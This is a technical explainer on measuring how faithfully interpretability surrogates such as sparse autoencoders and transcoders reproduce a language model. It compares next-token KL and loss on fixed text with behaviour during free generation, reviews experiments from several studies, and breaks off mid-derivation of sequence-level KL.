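# Per-token fidelity and fidelity over generated text in language model surrogates

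## Surrogates, next-token scores and generated text

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of it. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks work internally, often replace some of a network's parts with simpler ones that a person can understand, then study this altered copy instead. The copy is called a *surrogate*, and the network it stands in for is the *original model*. A surrogate is worth studying only to the extent that it behaves like the original. The usual check takes little compute. Both models read the same existing text, and the researcher compares their predictions for each next piece. But people use language models mostly to write text, and each piece a model writes becomes part of what it reads next. Agreement on existing text does not by itself show that a surrogate would still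 behave like the original once each model is reading its own output.

### Predicting and generating

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a *token* as a word or part of a word. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens of thousands of them. For a given context, the network computes a score for each token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, called the *next-token distribution*. In the textbook's example, after the context "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

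To generate text, a program must pick one token from the distribution. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, so the same model with the same context always produces the same continuation. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "all" is chosen with probability 0.44. (Many systems first divide the scores by a number called the temperature; a value below one makes likely tokens more likely.) With either method, the chosen token is added to the context and the network runs again. After "all", "the" has a probability of 0.77. If the draw had produced "your" instead, the network would have returned a different distribution because the context would have been different. A continuation generated this way, one token at a time, is called a *rollout*.

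A model can instead be scored on *fixed text*, meaning text that exists before the test. At each position, the network receives the true text up to that point and returns its distribution over the next token. The test then adds the true token, whatever the network predicted, so a mistake never becomes context for a later prediction. This is called *teacher forcing*, and developers also train language models this way. Jurafsky and Martin compare it to a game of Claude Shannon's in which a player guesses a passage piece by piece and hears the right answer after every miss. A player who guesses the fifth word badly still has five correct words to go on at the sixth. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) contrasts training, which checks predictions on correct prefixes, with use at test time, when the model predicts from prefixes it generated itself.

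### The readable parts

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers, and these vectors are called the *residual stream*. In each layer, an attention sublayer moves information between positions, and a second sublayer, an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately. Both add their results to the stream. The numbers passing through the network are its *activations*.

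A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, approximates one such activation vector. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which an encoder turns the vector x into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder adds up the directions belonging to the non-zero entries to give an approximation x̂. Training reduces the squared distance between x and x̂. A penalty on the size of z, or a rule that keeps only the k largest entries, keeps z sparse. Researchers hope that each entry stands for something a person can name. *Splicing in* the SAE means replacing x with x̂ and letting the rest of the network compute from it.

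A *transcoder* takes the input to an MLP sublayer and approximates the sublayer's output, whereas an SAE reconstructs the same activation it is given. The transcoder does this through a wide hidden layer in which few units are active at once. This lets researchers trace how one interpretable feature affects another across the sublayer for inputs in general, which SAEs do not allow, according to *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024).

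In a *cross-layer transcoder*, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with such features. The resulting model's most probable next token matched the original's on 50% of a set of prompts that excluded those the original got wrong or that were too easy for it. They note that errors can compound across layers. This happens within a single prediction, unlike the growth of errors over a run of generated tokens.

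*Parameter decomposition* splits the weights instead of the activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, express each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, W ≈ Σ u vᵀ. Each piece responds to one input direction (v) and writes to one output direction (u). A second trained network estimates which pieces matter at each position, and the surrogate runs with the others switched off. In their four-layer, 67-million-parameter model, about 10,000 pieces were in use overall, and an average position needed 205. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decompose single weight matrices in models as large as Qwen-3-8B, and point out that a transcoder is a special case of the same scheme.

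Researchers can build a surrogate using pretrained versions of these parts. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs and a type of transcoder for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters.

### Loss, KL divergence and total variation

For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens, the original model's distribution at one position in a text might be P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the surrogate's might be Q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

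The most common score is *cross-entropy loss*, measured in nats. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the token that came next. If the first token came next, the original's loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 and the surrogate's is −ln 0.6 = 0.51. The loss for a whole text is the average over its positions.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, compares the two distributions directly and needs no true token:

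KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)] = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.108 − 0.081 + 0 = 0.027 nats.

KL is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. The *forward* KL above weights each token by the original's probability, while the *reverse* KL, which is 0.029 in this example, weights it by the surrogate's.

*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences, here (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) / 2 = 0.1. The probabilities that the two models give to any set of tokens differ by at most this much. The *acceptance rate* is one minus the total variation, or 0.9. It is the highest probability with which the two models can pick the same token if a program coordinates their random draws to make them agree as often as possible. Total variation never exceeds the square root of half the KL (a bound of 0.116 in the example), so a tiny KL at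 a position guarantees a fairly small total variation there.

Loss offers no such guarantee. Suppose the second token was the true one. The original's loss is then 1.61 and the surrogate's is 1.20, so the surrogate scores better at a position where it departs from the model it is supposed to reproduce. If the original had generated the text, the tokens would be drawn from P and the surrogate's expected excess loss would equal the KL, 0.027 nats. This identity does not hold on text from other sources, where departures that lower the loss can cancel those that raise it.

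In a more extreme case, the original model's next-token distribution is P = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the surrogate's is Q = (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), and the first token is the true one. The losses are identical, but the KL divergence is 0.42 nats and the total variation distance is 0.3. This difference matters for generation because any token with some probability can be drawn and then stay in the context. The surrogate draws the third token four times in ten and the original once in ten, so their texts will soon diverge. For someone who wants to know how the model arrives at right answers, there is some merit in the argument that disagreement over tokens that did not occur is mostly noise and needs no explanation, but the argument is much weaker for generation.

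Under greedy decoding, the chosen token can change even when the KL divergence between the next-token distributions is very small. Greedy decoding picks the first token from both P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and Q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), whose KL divergence is about 0.027 nats. It picks different tokens from P = (0.41, 0.40, 0.19) and Q = (0.40, 0.41, 0.19), although their KL divergence is only about 0.00025 nats, roughly a hundredth as large.

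### Loss recovered and compute recovered

A bare rise in loss is hard to read. Papers on SAEs have therefore tended to report *loss recovered*, which *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) sets out as three runs over the same text. One uses the original model, one uses the model with the SAE spliced in, and one sets the activations at that layer to zero. The score is the share of the damage from zeroing that the SAE avoids:

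loss recovered = (ablated loss − spliced loss) / (ablated loss − original loss).

Suppose the original loss is 2 nats, the spliced loss 3 and the ablated loss 13. Loss recovered is then 10/11, or 91%, even though the typical probability on the true token (the geometric mean) falls from about 13.5% to about 5%. The score is high because the ablated loss is so high. Zeroing the whole residual stream at some layer removes everything the network has computed about the text up to that point, and the resulting loss of 13 is worse than the 10.8 from guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens. If zeroing had raised the loss only to 5, the same surrogate would have scored 67%. Comparing scores across layers or models therefore requires knowing all three losses.

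The measure is still in use. The SAEs in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) score between about 0.94 and 0.98. These scores are so close together and so near the top of the scale that differences between them are hard to interpret.

Gao and colleagues raised this objection in 2024 and proposed measuring instead how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the spliced model's loss. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in huge amounts of text.) They had trained an SAE with 16 million latents, the entries of z, on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the network. Measured against zero ablation, it recovered 98.2% of the loss. With the same SAE spliced in, GPT-4 only matched the loss of a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. These figures are two years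 old and come from a single SAE at a single layer, so they are better evidence about the two measures than about what SAEs can do now.

Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure *pretraining compute recovered*. They note that it is rarely reported, and the GPT-4 SAE was the only other method they knew of with a published value. They calculate it from the original model's training curve, as the percentage of training at which the original had the same loss as the surrogate. The original model's final loss is 2.71 nats. With every rank-one piece switched on, the surrogate's loss is 2.72 and compute recovered is 82%. When they scale the unimportant pieces down by random amounts, the loss is 2.84 and compute recovered is 27%. With only the pieces judged important, which is the surrogate a person would want to read, the loss ranges from 2.94 to 3.02 depending on the cutoff, and compute recovered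 from 12% to 8%.

The drop is steep because late in training, a large increase in compute lowers loss very little, so a rise of 0.01 nats corresponds to 18% less compute. Loss recovered makes surrogates look too good, and compute recovered corrects this, perhaps too strongly. The score also depends on how the original was trained. If developers kept training far into the flat part of the curve, the same rise in loss will look worse, and Bushnaq and colleagues caution that comparisons between models assume similarly efficient training. Compute recovered is also still calculated from loss. A surrogate with the same loss as a half-trained model need not make the same predictions as that model or the original, and only a comparison of distributions, such as KL, would reveal the difference.

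### Scoring at the output

All these scores require running the network to its end. Measuring the distance between x and its reconstruction x̂ would take less compute, and SAE training already minimises that distance. It works as a substitute within one family of SAEs. At fixed sparsity and varying size, Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between squared error and KL at the output, but the relation could break when they changed the number of active latents after training.

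In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested SAE reconstructions on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. Across two million tokens, Gurnee replaced residual-stream activations with their SAE reconstructions, then with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the next-token predictions roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was smaller, between 0.9 and 1.7. The gap persisted when Gurnee altered only one position in the text, and it also appeared at the positions that followed. So even in a teacher-forced test, where the tokens stay correct, attention carries errors in the activations forward to later positions.

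At first it was unclear why the reconstructions were so harmful. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison and found the same gap, but questioned the baseline. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a step in a uniformly random direction is mostly along directions to which the network is insensitive. When they instead stepped along the difference between two vectors with the statistics of real activations, the KL was generally close to that of the SAE errors. The two were almost equal at layer 6, though other layers varied a good deal. SAE errors therefore look more like ordinary movement in activation space than a peculiar defect. Even so, two errors of the same length can differ severalfold in their effect on the predictions.

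*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) gives another reason to distrust scores taken at the splice itself. In some models a single direction carries almost all the variance of the activations, so an SAE can explain nearly all the variance by reproducing that direction alone. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The size of the distortion depends on the model and on preprocessing, and it is slight in several published sets of SAEs, but the explained-variance score alone doesn't show how large it is.

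The relevant measure is therefore how close the surrogate's outputs are to the original's, and per-token KL averaged over fixed text captures this better than loss does. But the surrogate did not generate any of that text. In a rollout, it will eventually sample a token that the original would rarely have sampled, and it then predicts from a context that the test may never have included. Even if the divergence is small at each token, it can add up over a whole continuation. Few researchers have let their surrogates generate text freely. What does a small average KL on fixed text imply about text that the surrogate generates itself?

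## Splicing in the surrogate and letting it generate

A surrogate's score on fixed text depends on both how good its parts are and how the researcher ran it. Bushnaq and colleagues found that transcoders that added about 0.2 nats to a model's loss in one set-up added about 3 nats in another. A small KL therefore means little unless the reader knows which layers the researcher replaced, which activations the replacements received, and at which token positions they were active. These choices also determine whether the surrogate can generate text at all.

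### Layers, inputs and positions

Replacing a single layer shows how well one part works while the rest of the network stays intact, and Gao and colleagues tested their GPT-4 SAE this way. Reading the whole computation requires replacing every layer, and single-layer scores are a poor guide to how much that will raise the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders for the four MLPs of their small model one layer at a time. Replacing one MLP raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 nats on average. Replacing all four together raised it by 0.56 to 0.99 nats, somewhat more than the sum of the four separate rises.

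When a surrogate contains several replacements, the researcher has to decide what input each one receives. At a given layer, the original model computes an activation h, and the altered network computes ĥ, which includes any errors from earlier replacements. A replacement R computes R(h) under a *clean-input* protocol and R(ĥ) under an *error-propagating* protocol. The two protocols give the same result at the first replaced layer and differ after that. The clean-input protocol isolates the quality of each replacement, but the network it tests can't run by itself, because the original model has to run alongside it on the same text to supply h at every layer.

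For a surrogate to take the original model's place, the replacements also have to be active at every token position and take their inputs from the altered network. A transformer computes activations at every position of the prompt, and attention at later positions draws on them. If the replacements are active only on the prompt, the original model generates the answer using slightly distorted prompt activations. If they are active only on the generated tokens, the surrogate generates the answer using the original model's undistorted prompt activations.

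### Errors across layers and errors across tokens

Errors can grow within one forward pass, where an error at layer 3 changes the input to layer 4, whose replacement may then make a larger error. They can also grow over a rollout, because an unusual token stays in the context and affects every later prediction. A surrogate may have either problem without the other. Researchers use the terms "teacher forcing" and "online" in both settings.

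In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for several layers of the residual stream in Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B. Much of the information at a late layer is already present at an earlier one, so SAEs trained separately learn it repeatedly. Their method fits an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that predicts the activation at one chosen layer from the activation at the previous chosen layer, then trains the later SAE only on what the map fails to predict. To rebuild the full activation, it applies the map to the previous chosen layer's reconstruction and adds the later SAE's output.

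Poduval and colleagues call a mode teacher-forced when each SAE receives the clean activation from an unmodified pass, and sequential-online when each SAE receives the activation that results from the earlier replacements. Both modes run over existing text without generating any tokens, so both are teacher-forced in the usual sense of the term.

| | Replacements receive clean activations | Replacements receive earlier layers' errors |
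|---|---|---|
| **Fixed text** | "Teacher-forced" in Poduval and colleagues | "Sequential-online" in Poduval and colleagues |
| **The surrogate's own text** | Possible only with the original model running alongside | The surrogate generates by itself |

The difference between the two modes on fixed text is large. In Gemma-2-9B, with 160 active latents per layer and four to seven layers replaced, the residualized SAEs raised the loss by 0.026 to 0.058 nats when they received clean activations and by 0.743 to 1.093 nats when errors carried forward. The smallest rise with errors carried forward was about 13 times the largest with clean activations. Ordinary SAEs did worse, raising the loss by 1.591 to 2.371 nats when errors carried forward. With a rise of 1.591 nats, the typical probability of the true token is about a fifth of what it was under the original model.

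In the Pythia experiment, which replaced four layers, the original model's loss was 2.260. The residualized SAEs reached 2.398 with clean activations and 320 active latents per layer. With errors carried forward, ordinary SAEs did better when very few latents were active, and residualized SAEs did better at 160 and 320 active latents per layer.

The clean-activation comparison favours the new method mainly because its reconstruction can use more latents, which has little to do with errors. An ordinary residual-stream SAE overwrites the entire activation, so if the last one receives a clean activation, it erases the effects of all earlier replacements and the score depends on that SAE alone. According to the paper's equations, the residualized reconstruction at the same layer also uses the latents of every earlier chosen layer, which gives it up to four times as many active latents in Pythia.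 For a surrogate running by itself, the relevant figures are those that let errors propagate.

Poduval and colleagues also measured whether the damage from several layers adds up. Their *overinteraction* score is the rise in loss from replacing all the layers together, minus the sum of the rises from replacing each one alone. For ordinary SAEs in Pythia it was strongly negative, so the joint damage was well below the sum. One likely reason is that SAEs at different layers lose much of the same information, so replacing more layers removes less new information. The residualized SAEs scored much closer to zero once at least 80 latents were active. Their joint damage is therefore easier to predict from single layers, but it can still be large.

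### Surrogates fitted to one protocol

Bushnaq and colleagues tested what happens when a surrogate trained under one protocol runs under another. They trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders for the MLPs of the 67-million-parameter, four-layer model whose weights they had decomposed. All training minimised the KL at the output. Some transcoders received clean activations during training, and others received activations carrying earlier errors. The table gives the rise in loss with all four MLPs replaced; cells starting with "from" give the best result.

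| Surrogate | Tested on clean inputs | Tested with errors carried forward |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on clean inputs | from 0.18 nats | 2.9 to 3.5 nats |
| Per-layer transcoders trained with errors carried forward | 1.6 to 2.2 nats | from 0.32 nats |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 nats | 0.32 to 0.42 nats |

Cross-layer transcoders followed the same pattern. The transcoders trained with errors carried forward failed on clean inputs, which should have made their job easier if each had learned what its MLP does. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders had learned to compensate for the particular errors of the transcoders before them. Without those errors, the compensation itself becomes an error. Such a surrogate can have a good output KL while its parts do something quite different from the parts they replaced.

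The paper's own surrogate was about equally good under both protocols. It runs the original architecture with some of the rank-one pieces of each weight matrix switched off. During training, random subsets of pieces were switched off in random subsets of matrices, so it was trained on many mixtures of intact and altered layers. But transcoders tested under the protocol they were trained on often beat it, and when only one layer was replaced, the best transcoders did roughly twice as well.

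The error-propagating column is the relevant one for generation, and someone who cares only about outputs might accept compensating errors. But the compensation was fitted to errors on the training text. It may fail once the surrogate generates its own context, because its activations change and the errors may change with them. The experiment didn't test this, since every score came from fixed text, but it does show that a modest-looking change in inputs can multiply the damage by up to 20.

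### Reconstruction error and output KL can disagree

An SAE or transcoder usually learns to reproduce an activation or a sublayer's output, so developers tend to compare surrogates by reconstruction error. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a case where reconstruction error ranks surrogates in the wrong order. They kept only the most active of an MLP's own neurons at each position and set the others to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with four billion parameters, this did badly by both measures. The reconstruction error was larger than that from always guessing the average output.

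Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a single linear map to correct the pruned MLP's output. This brought the KL below that of the transcoders, though the reconstruction error remained substantially higher. Adding more trainable terms reduced the reconstruction error but did not change the KL. The result held across several models. So some of what a transcoder reconstructs has no effect on the predictions, and a surrogate can leave it out. The comparison slightly favored the linear map, because they trained it partly on KL, which they also used to score it.

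The same thing happened with residualized SAEs. They recovered less of the variance in Pythia's activations than ordinary SAEs at every sparsity (78% to 86%, against 82% to 90%), but still gave a lower loss in most of the comparisons. So output KL is a better measure than variance recovered for ranking surrogates that will be used for their predictions.

One study gives a reason not to ignore reconstruction error. In *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation*, Yu, Wang and Chen (2026) replaced blocks of a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter language model with a module designed to save computation, not to be readable. They trained the module either to reproduce the replaced blocks' output or to predict the next token, using the same optimiser and number of updates. Next-token training gave a loss 0.19 nats lower on text like the training text, but training on the blocks' output gave the lower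 loss in all nine paired comparisons on text from a different distribution.

A surrogate's own rollouts also shift the input distribution, though probably less than the shift Yu and colleagues tested. Their result gives reason to suspect that training only on outputs teaches shortcuts that work on familiar text. It can't show which kind of surrogate would drift less while generating, because their modules were not interpretable and they didn't test on text the model had generated.

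### Replacement models that cannot generate

Some surrogates agree perfectly with the original model but can't be tested by having them generate text. The most widely known comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who build two different surrogates from the same cross-layer transcoder.

The one they mostly study is a *local replacement model*, which belongs to a single prompt. To build it, they run the original model on the prompt and record which positions attend to which, along with the scaling factors in the normalisation steps. They hold all of these fixed. At each layer and position they also store the difference between the true MLP output y and the transcoder's version ŷ. The local model then uses

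ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y,

so every activation and every output score matches the original exactly. The match is true by construction and would hold for a transcoder with random weights, which would merely have enormous error terms. On one example prompt, for a transcoder with 10 million features, 61% of the influence on the output traced back through features to the prompt's tokens. The remaining 39% began at the stored errors.

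When a token sampled from this local model is appended to the text, the new position has no stored error, recorded attention pattern or scaling factor. Getting them requires running the original model on the longer text, which makes the local model agree with the original again by construction. A rollout made this way would reproduce the original's text perfectly, so it would not test the local model. Leaving out the stored errors at new positions would make generation possible, but it would also produce a different and less accurate model.

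Ameisen and colleagues tested how the local model responds to a disturbance by changing its activations and making the corresponding change in the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancy then grew considerably from layer to layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged far more than their directions. Although this growth was across layers on a fixed prompt, it suggests that the local model stops being a good guide once anything about its prompt changes, including when a new token is added.

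The other model, the full replacement model, replaces every MLP output with the transcoder's reconstruction, has no error terms and computes attention normally. It doesn't depend on a stored prompt, so it can run on any text, including text it generates. Its features were trained only on the original model's activations but have to work on altered ones, which makes it an error-propagating surrogate.

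Its agreement with the original is much less impressive. The 50% match on hard prompts, those where the original gave the right token less than 80% probability, came from the largest version, with 10 million features. Agreement on ordinary text would be higher, because many tokens, such as the second half of a common word, are nearly certain for any competent model. But a rollout will regularly reach uncertain positions, where the text can turn in a new direction. Ameisen and colleagues scored one token per prompt, so it is unknown how the full replacement model writes over hundreds of tokens.

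### Sample generations without scores

In a 2024 online discussion of a set of SAEs, one participant asked the developer what happened to the loss with all the SAEs inserted at once, and whether the developer had tried talking to the patched models. The developer had inserted only one SAE at a time and had not really explored sampling from a model with an SAE in it. A few brief experiments with earlier SAEs and smaller models had shown no obvious pattern in the errors.

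Few quantitative results exist for generated text. Bushnaq and colleagues published sample generations without scores. Two attempts to rewrite a layer in natural language have scores only for next-token predictions. Benchmark results on generated answers exist for SAEs in a vision-language model and for a kind of transcoder in reasoning models. These results cover accuracy, length and the frequency of particular words, but not the divergence between the original and spliced models' distributions over continuations.

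The samples from Bushnaq and colleagues come from their *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD). A second network gives each rank-one piece of the weights an importance between 0 and 1 at every position. The surrogate can then scale each piece by any factor from its importance up to 1, so essential pieces are kept while the rest can be reduced or removed. If the importances are right, the choice of factors should have little effect on the output. On fixed text, with simple rules for choosing the factors, the surrogate's loss was at most 0.31 nats above the original's.

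A harder test uses an optimiser to search for the permitted factors that make the surrogate's predictions differ most from the original's. On 128 sequences of 512 tokens, the KL was 0.83 nats after 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that guessed evenly among all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary could not have a forward KL above 10.8 nats. With enough searching, the supposedly unimportant pieces can make the surrogate confidently wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues don't regard complete robustness to such a search as desirable, but they acknowledge that their decomposition is not at all robust at 160 steps or more.

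They then generated text with the surrogate and compared its continuations with the original model's for each way of choosing the factors. They judged that the text mostly resembled the original's behaviour, in line with the losses. Even with factors from a 20-step adversarial search, the text was not complete nonsense.

This is encouraging, but the comparison is by eye. Two continuations can both be fluent but about different things, and a 67-million-parameter model isn't very fluent anyway. The adversarial scores can't substitute for a measurement on generated text, because the optimiser searched over scaling factors with the text held fixed, whereas in a rollout the text changes and the rule for the factors doesn't.

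### Layers rewritten in natural language

A more ambitious surrogate replaces part of the network with written descriptions. In an SAE, the encoder determines which latents are active. If each latent has an accurate description, such as "names of rivers", another language model could replace the encoder by using the description and the text to determine whether the latent is active. EleutherAI, a research group, tried this at layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B, using an SAE with 131,000 latents, around 50 of which are active at a time.

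Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, served as the reader. Given a description and a 32-token text, it had to predict whether the latent was active at the last token. With the better of two sets of descriptions, it recognised about 42% of the active latents. The 70-billion-parameter version recognised 44%. Giving the smaller model each description's score from an earlier test raised its figure to 58%.

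The reader also correctly rejected about 90% of the inactive latents, but with some 131,000 latents, the other 10% amounts to about 13,000 false alarms, compared with 50 latents that should be active. EleutherAI estimates that the reader would have to reject at least 99.9% of inactive latents correctly. When the reader predicted how strongly an active latent responded, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the true values.

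To measure the effect on predictions, EleutherAI made the task much easier by asking the reader to judge only latents that were active and by supplying their true strengths. The KL over 1,000 prompts still varied far more than with the intact SAE, and it passed 10 nats on prompts where the reader missed some of the most active latents. However, keeping just the strongest 20% of the correct latents gave a KL of the same order of magnitude as keeping all of them. EleutherAI infers from these next-token scores that partial recognition can be enough for "coherent" text (its quotation marks). It left running benchmarks on the patched model for later work.

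Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried again without the shortcuts. They replaced one MLP of Pythia 160M with a transcoder of 32,768 latents, 32 of them active at once, and used Llama 3 8B to predict every latent's activation from its description. The raw predictions were far too high, so Paulo and Belrose rescaled them to match how often and how strongly each latent is actually active. The transcoder alone raised the loss to that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on 25% of the data. With all latents predicted from descriptions, the loss matched that of a checkpoint trained on 10 to 15% of the data, about the same as deleting the MLP's output.

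They measured this at the last token of each of 10,000 texts, which took 327 million predictions. At that rate, generating a single 1,000-token text would take about 33 million, and that amount of computation largely explains why nobody has generated text this way. A generation test would also tell us little yet, because a surrogate that does no better than one with the layer deleted has already failed on fixed text.

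### A surrogate that lost coherence

The clearest failure in generation comes from a model that takes images as input. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for five middle layers of LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which turns an image into a series of token positions and processes them together with the text. The training data was 1.5 billion tokens from a set of captioned images. On held-out examples from the same set, the SAEs' loss recovered was fairly competitive with that of published SAEs for text-only models.

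They then tested the model on three benchmarks of questions about images. With reconstructions at the image positions only, accuracy dropped slightly. With reconstructions at every position, accuracy fell almost to chance and the model failed to respond coherently, even though the loss-recovered score had been respectable.

The experiment changed several things at once, so the result does not prove that errors accumulate during generation. The loss was measured on captions, while the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions. Rajaram and colleagues consider this mismatch the likely cause, since the SAEs were trained mainly on captions with simple instructions. Splicing at every position also changed the model's activations on the question, so the model may have processed the question incorrectly before generating any text. The SAEs were extremely sparse too, with five latents active on average.

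Two more runs would separate these explanations. One would use reconstructions only on the question's text, and incoherent answers would then suggest that the model misreads the question. The other would use them only on the answer, so that incoherence would suggest a problem in writing it. Scoring the spliced model's next-token predictions on correct answers to the same benchmark questions would show whether the unfamiliar kind of text is enough to cause the failure without generation. As it stands, the result shows that a surrogate can pass a test on fixed text of one kind and still produce incoherent answers to questions of another kind.

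### A surrogate that kept going for thousands of tokens

The best evidence that a surrogate can generate at length comes from *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026). Hu and colleagues studied what changes when developers train an existing model further to make a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. They used two pairs of models. One was Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the reasoning model made from it, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the other was Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B.

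Their surrogate keeps the reasoning model's attention layers but uses the older model's MLPs. Beside each MLP sits a transcoder, which they call an *adapter*, whose output makes up the difference between the old MLP and the new one:

MLP output in the surrogate = old MLP(ĥ) + adapter(ĥ).

The replacement covers every layer, 28 in the smaller model and 64 in the larger, and each adapter receives activations that carry errors from earlier layers. Training reduced the KL at the output and the distance between the two models' activations. It also included a *bridging loss*, which compares the original's predictions with those of a mixture that runs the surrogate up to some layer and the original from there on, or the reverse. An adapter that only cancelled its neighbours' errors would do badly in such a mixture. Accordingly, when Hu and colleagues put adapters in only some of the layers, the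 KL was always lower than with adapters everywhere. The transcoders in Bushnaq and colleagues' experiment, which had no such training, behaved very differently when their inputs changed.

For the next-token test, Hu and colleagues measured how often the surrogate's most probable token differed from the original's, using five million tokens generated by the smaller reasoning model. The unmodified older model disagreed on only 39.2% of tokens, which shows that many tokens are easy. Swapping in the reasoning model's attention and other non-MLP parts reduced disagreement to 28.5%. Adding adapters reduced it to 13.6% with an average of 0.1 active features per token, and to 9.2% with 10. Retraining the MLPs directly, without requiring them to be readable, gave 8.5%.

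The surrogates then answered mathematics and science questions. Their text stayed coherent for thousands of tokens, and its length varied with the benchmark as the original's did. For the smaller model, responses averaged about 13,000 tokens on AIME25, a set of hard competition problems, and 4,000 on the easier MATH500. The larger surrogate nearly matched the original's accuracy. The smaller one fell short by about as much as the model with directly retrained MLPs. The likely cause is therefore the training text, which came from QwQ-32B and suited the larger pair better. The most closely studied version of the smaller surrogate averaged a score of 55.2% and 7,216 tokens per response across four benchmarks.

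Those results are compatible with frequent disagreement over individual tokens, because a long solution can be reworded in many places and still be correct. If the 9.2% rate held on the surrogate's own text, a 13,000-token response would contain around 1,200 positions where the two models' top tokens differ.

This surrogate keeps the old MLPs, which nobody has made interpretable, and its adapters supply only what later training added. Hu and colleagues found this difference much easier to model than the full computation. The adapters have far fewer active features than the 20 to 200 per token typical of a transcoder that reproduces a whole MLP. Because the surrogate starts out as a capable language model, one would expect its text to be coherent. Its success shows that small errors in every layer need not ruin a long rollout, but it doesn't show that a full replacement, like the cross-layer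 transcoder that matched half the hard tokens, could also sustain one.

Accuracy was also a poor measure of whether the text had changed. Hu and colleagues identified about 5,600 adapter features, 2.5% of the total, behind words of hesitation such as "wait". Removing them cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and shortened responses by more than half, from 7,200 tokens to 3,200 on AMC23, another competition set. Yet accuracy stayed the same on three of the four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, AIME25.

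In another experiment, Hu and colleagues compared fixed and generated text directly. They sorted the adapter's features into three classes and removed one class at a time from the smaller surrogate. After each removal, they measured the KL on a fixed set of reasoning transcripts, then had the surrogate generate new answers.

| Features removed | KL on fixed transcripts | Change in response length | Change in accuracy |
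|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.053 nats | −4,422 tokens | −2.9 points |
| General language | 0.054 nats | −2,240 tokens | −2.7 points |
| Mathematics, science and code | 0.025 nats | −1,186 tokens | −1.7 points |

The ranking by KL is roughly right, since the class with the smallest KL also had the smallest effects. But removing the reasoning features shortened the responses by twice as much as removing the general language features, even though the KL was almost the same. This is because the two removals affect different tokens. Removing the reasoning features most changes the predictions for "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which the model uses to reopen a problem it was about to finish. The predictions that change most without the general language features include those for "the" and "a", where a different choice often leaves the sentence much the same.

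## Choosing whose text to score

Per-token KL is an average over contexts, and the text a researcher scores determines which contexts are included. Per-token KL is exactly related to the divergence between whole continuations only if the right model wrote the text.

### From single tokens to whole continuations

Fix a prompt and a length of T tokens. The probability that the original writes a particular continuation y is the product of its next-token probabilities along the way:

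P(y) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(y_T | y₁ … y_T₋₁)

The surrogate's probability Q(y) is a product of the same form. The forward sequence-level KL is the ordinary KL with whole continuations in place of single tokens:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

Nobody can compute this sum directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and 1,000 tokens, it has 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ terms. But the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the log-ratio for a continuation splits into one piece per position. Writing y_<t for the tokens before position t:

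ln [P(y) / Q(y)] = Σ_t ln [P(y_t | y_<t) / Q(y_t | y_<t)]

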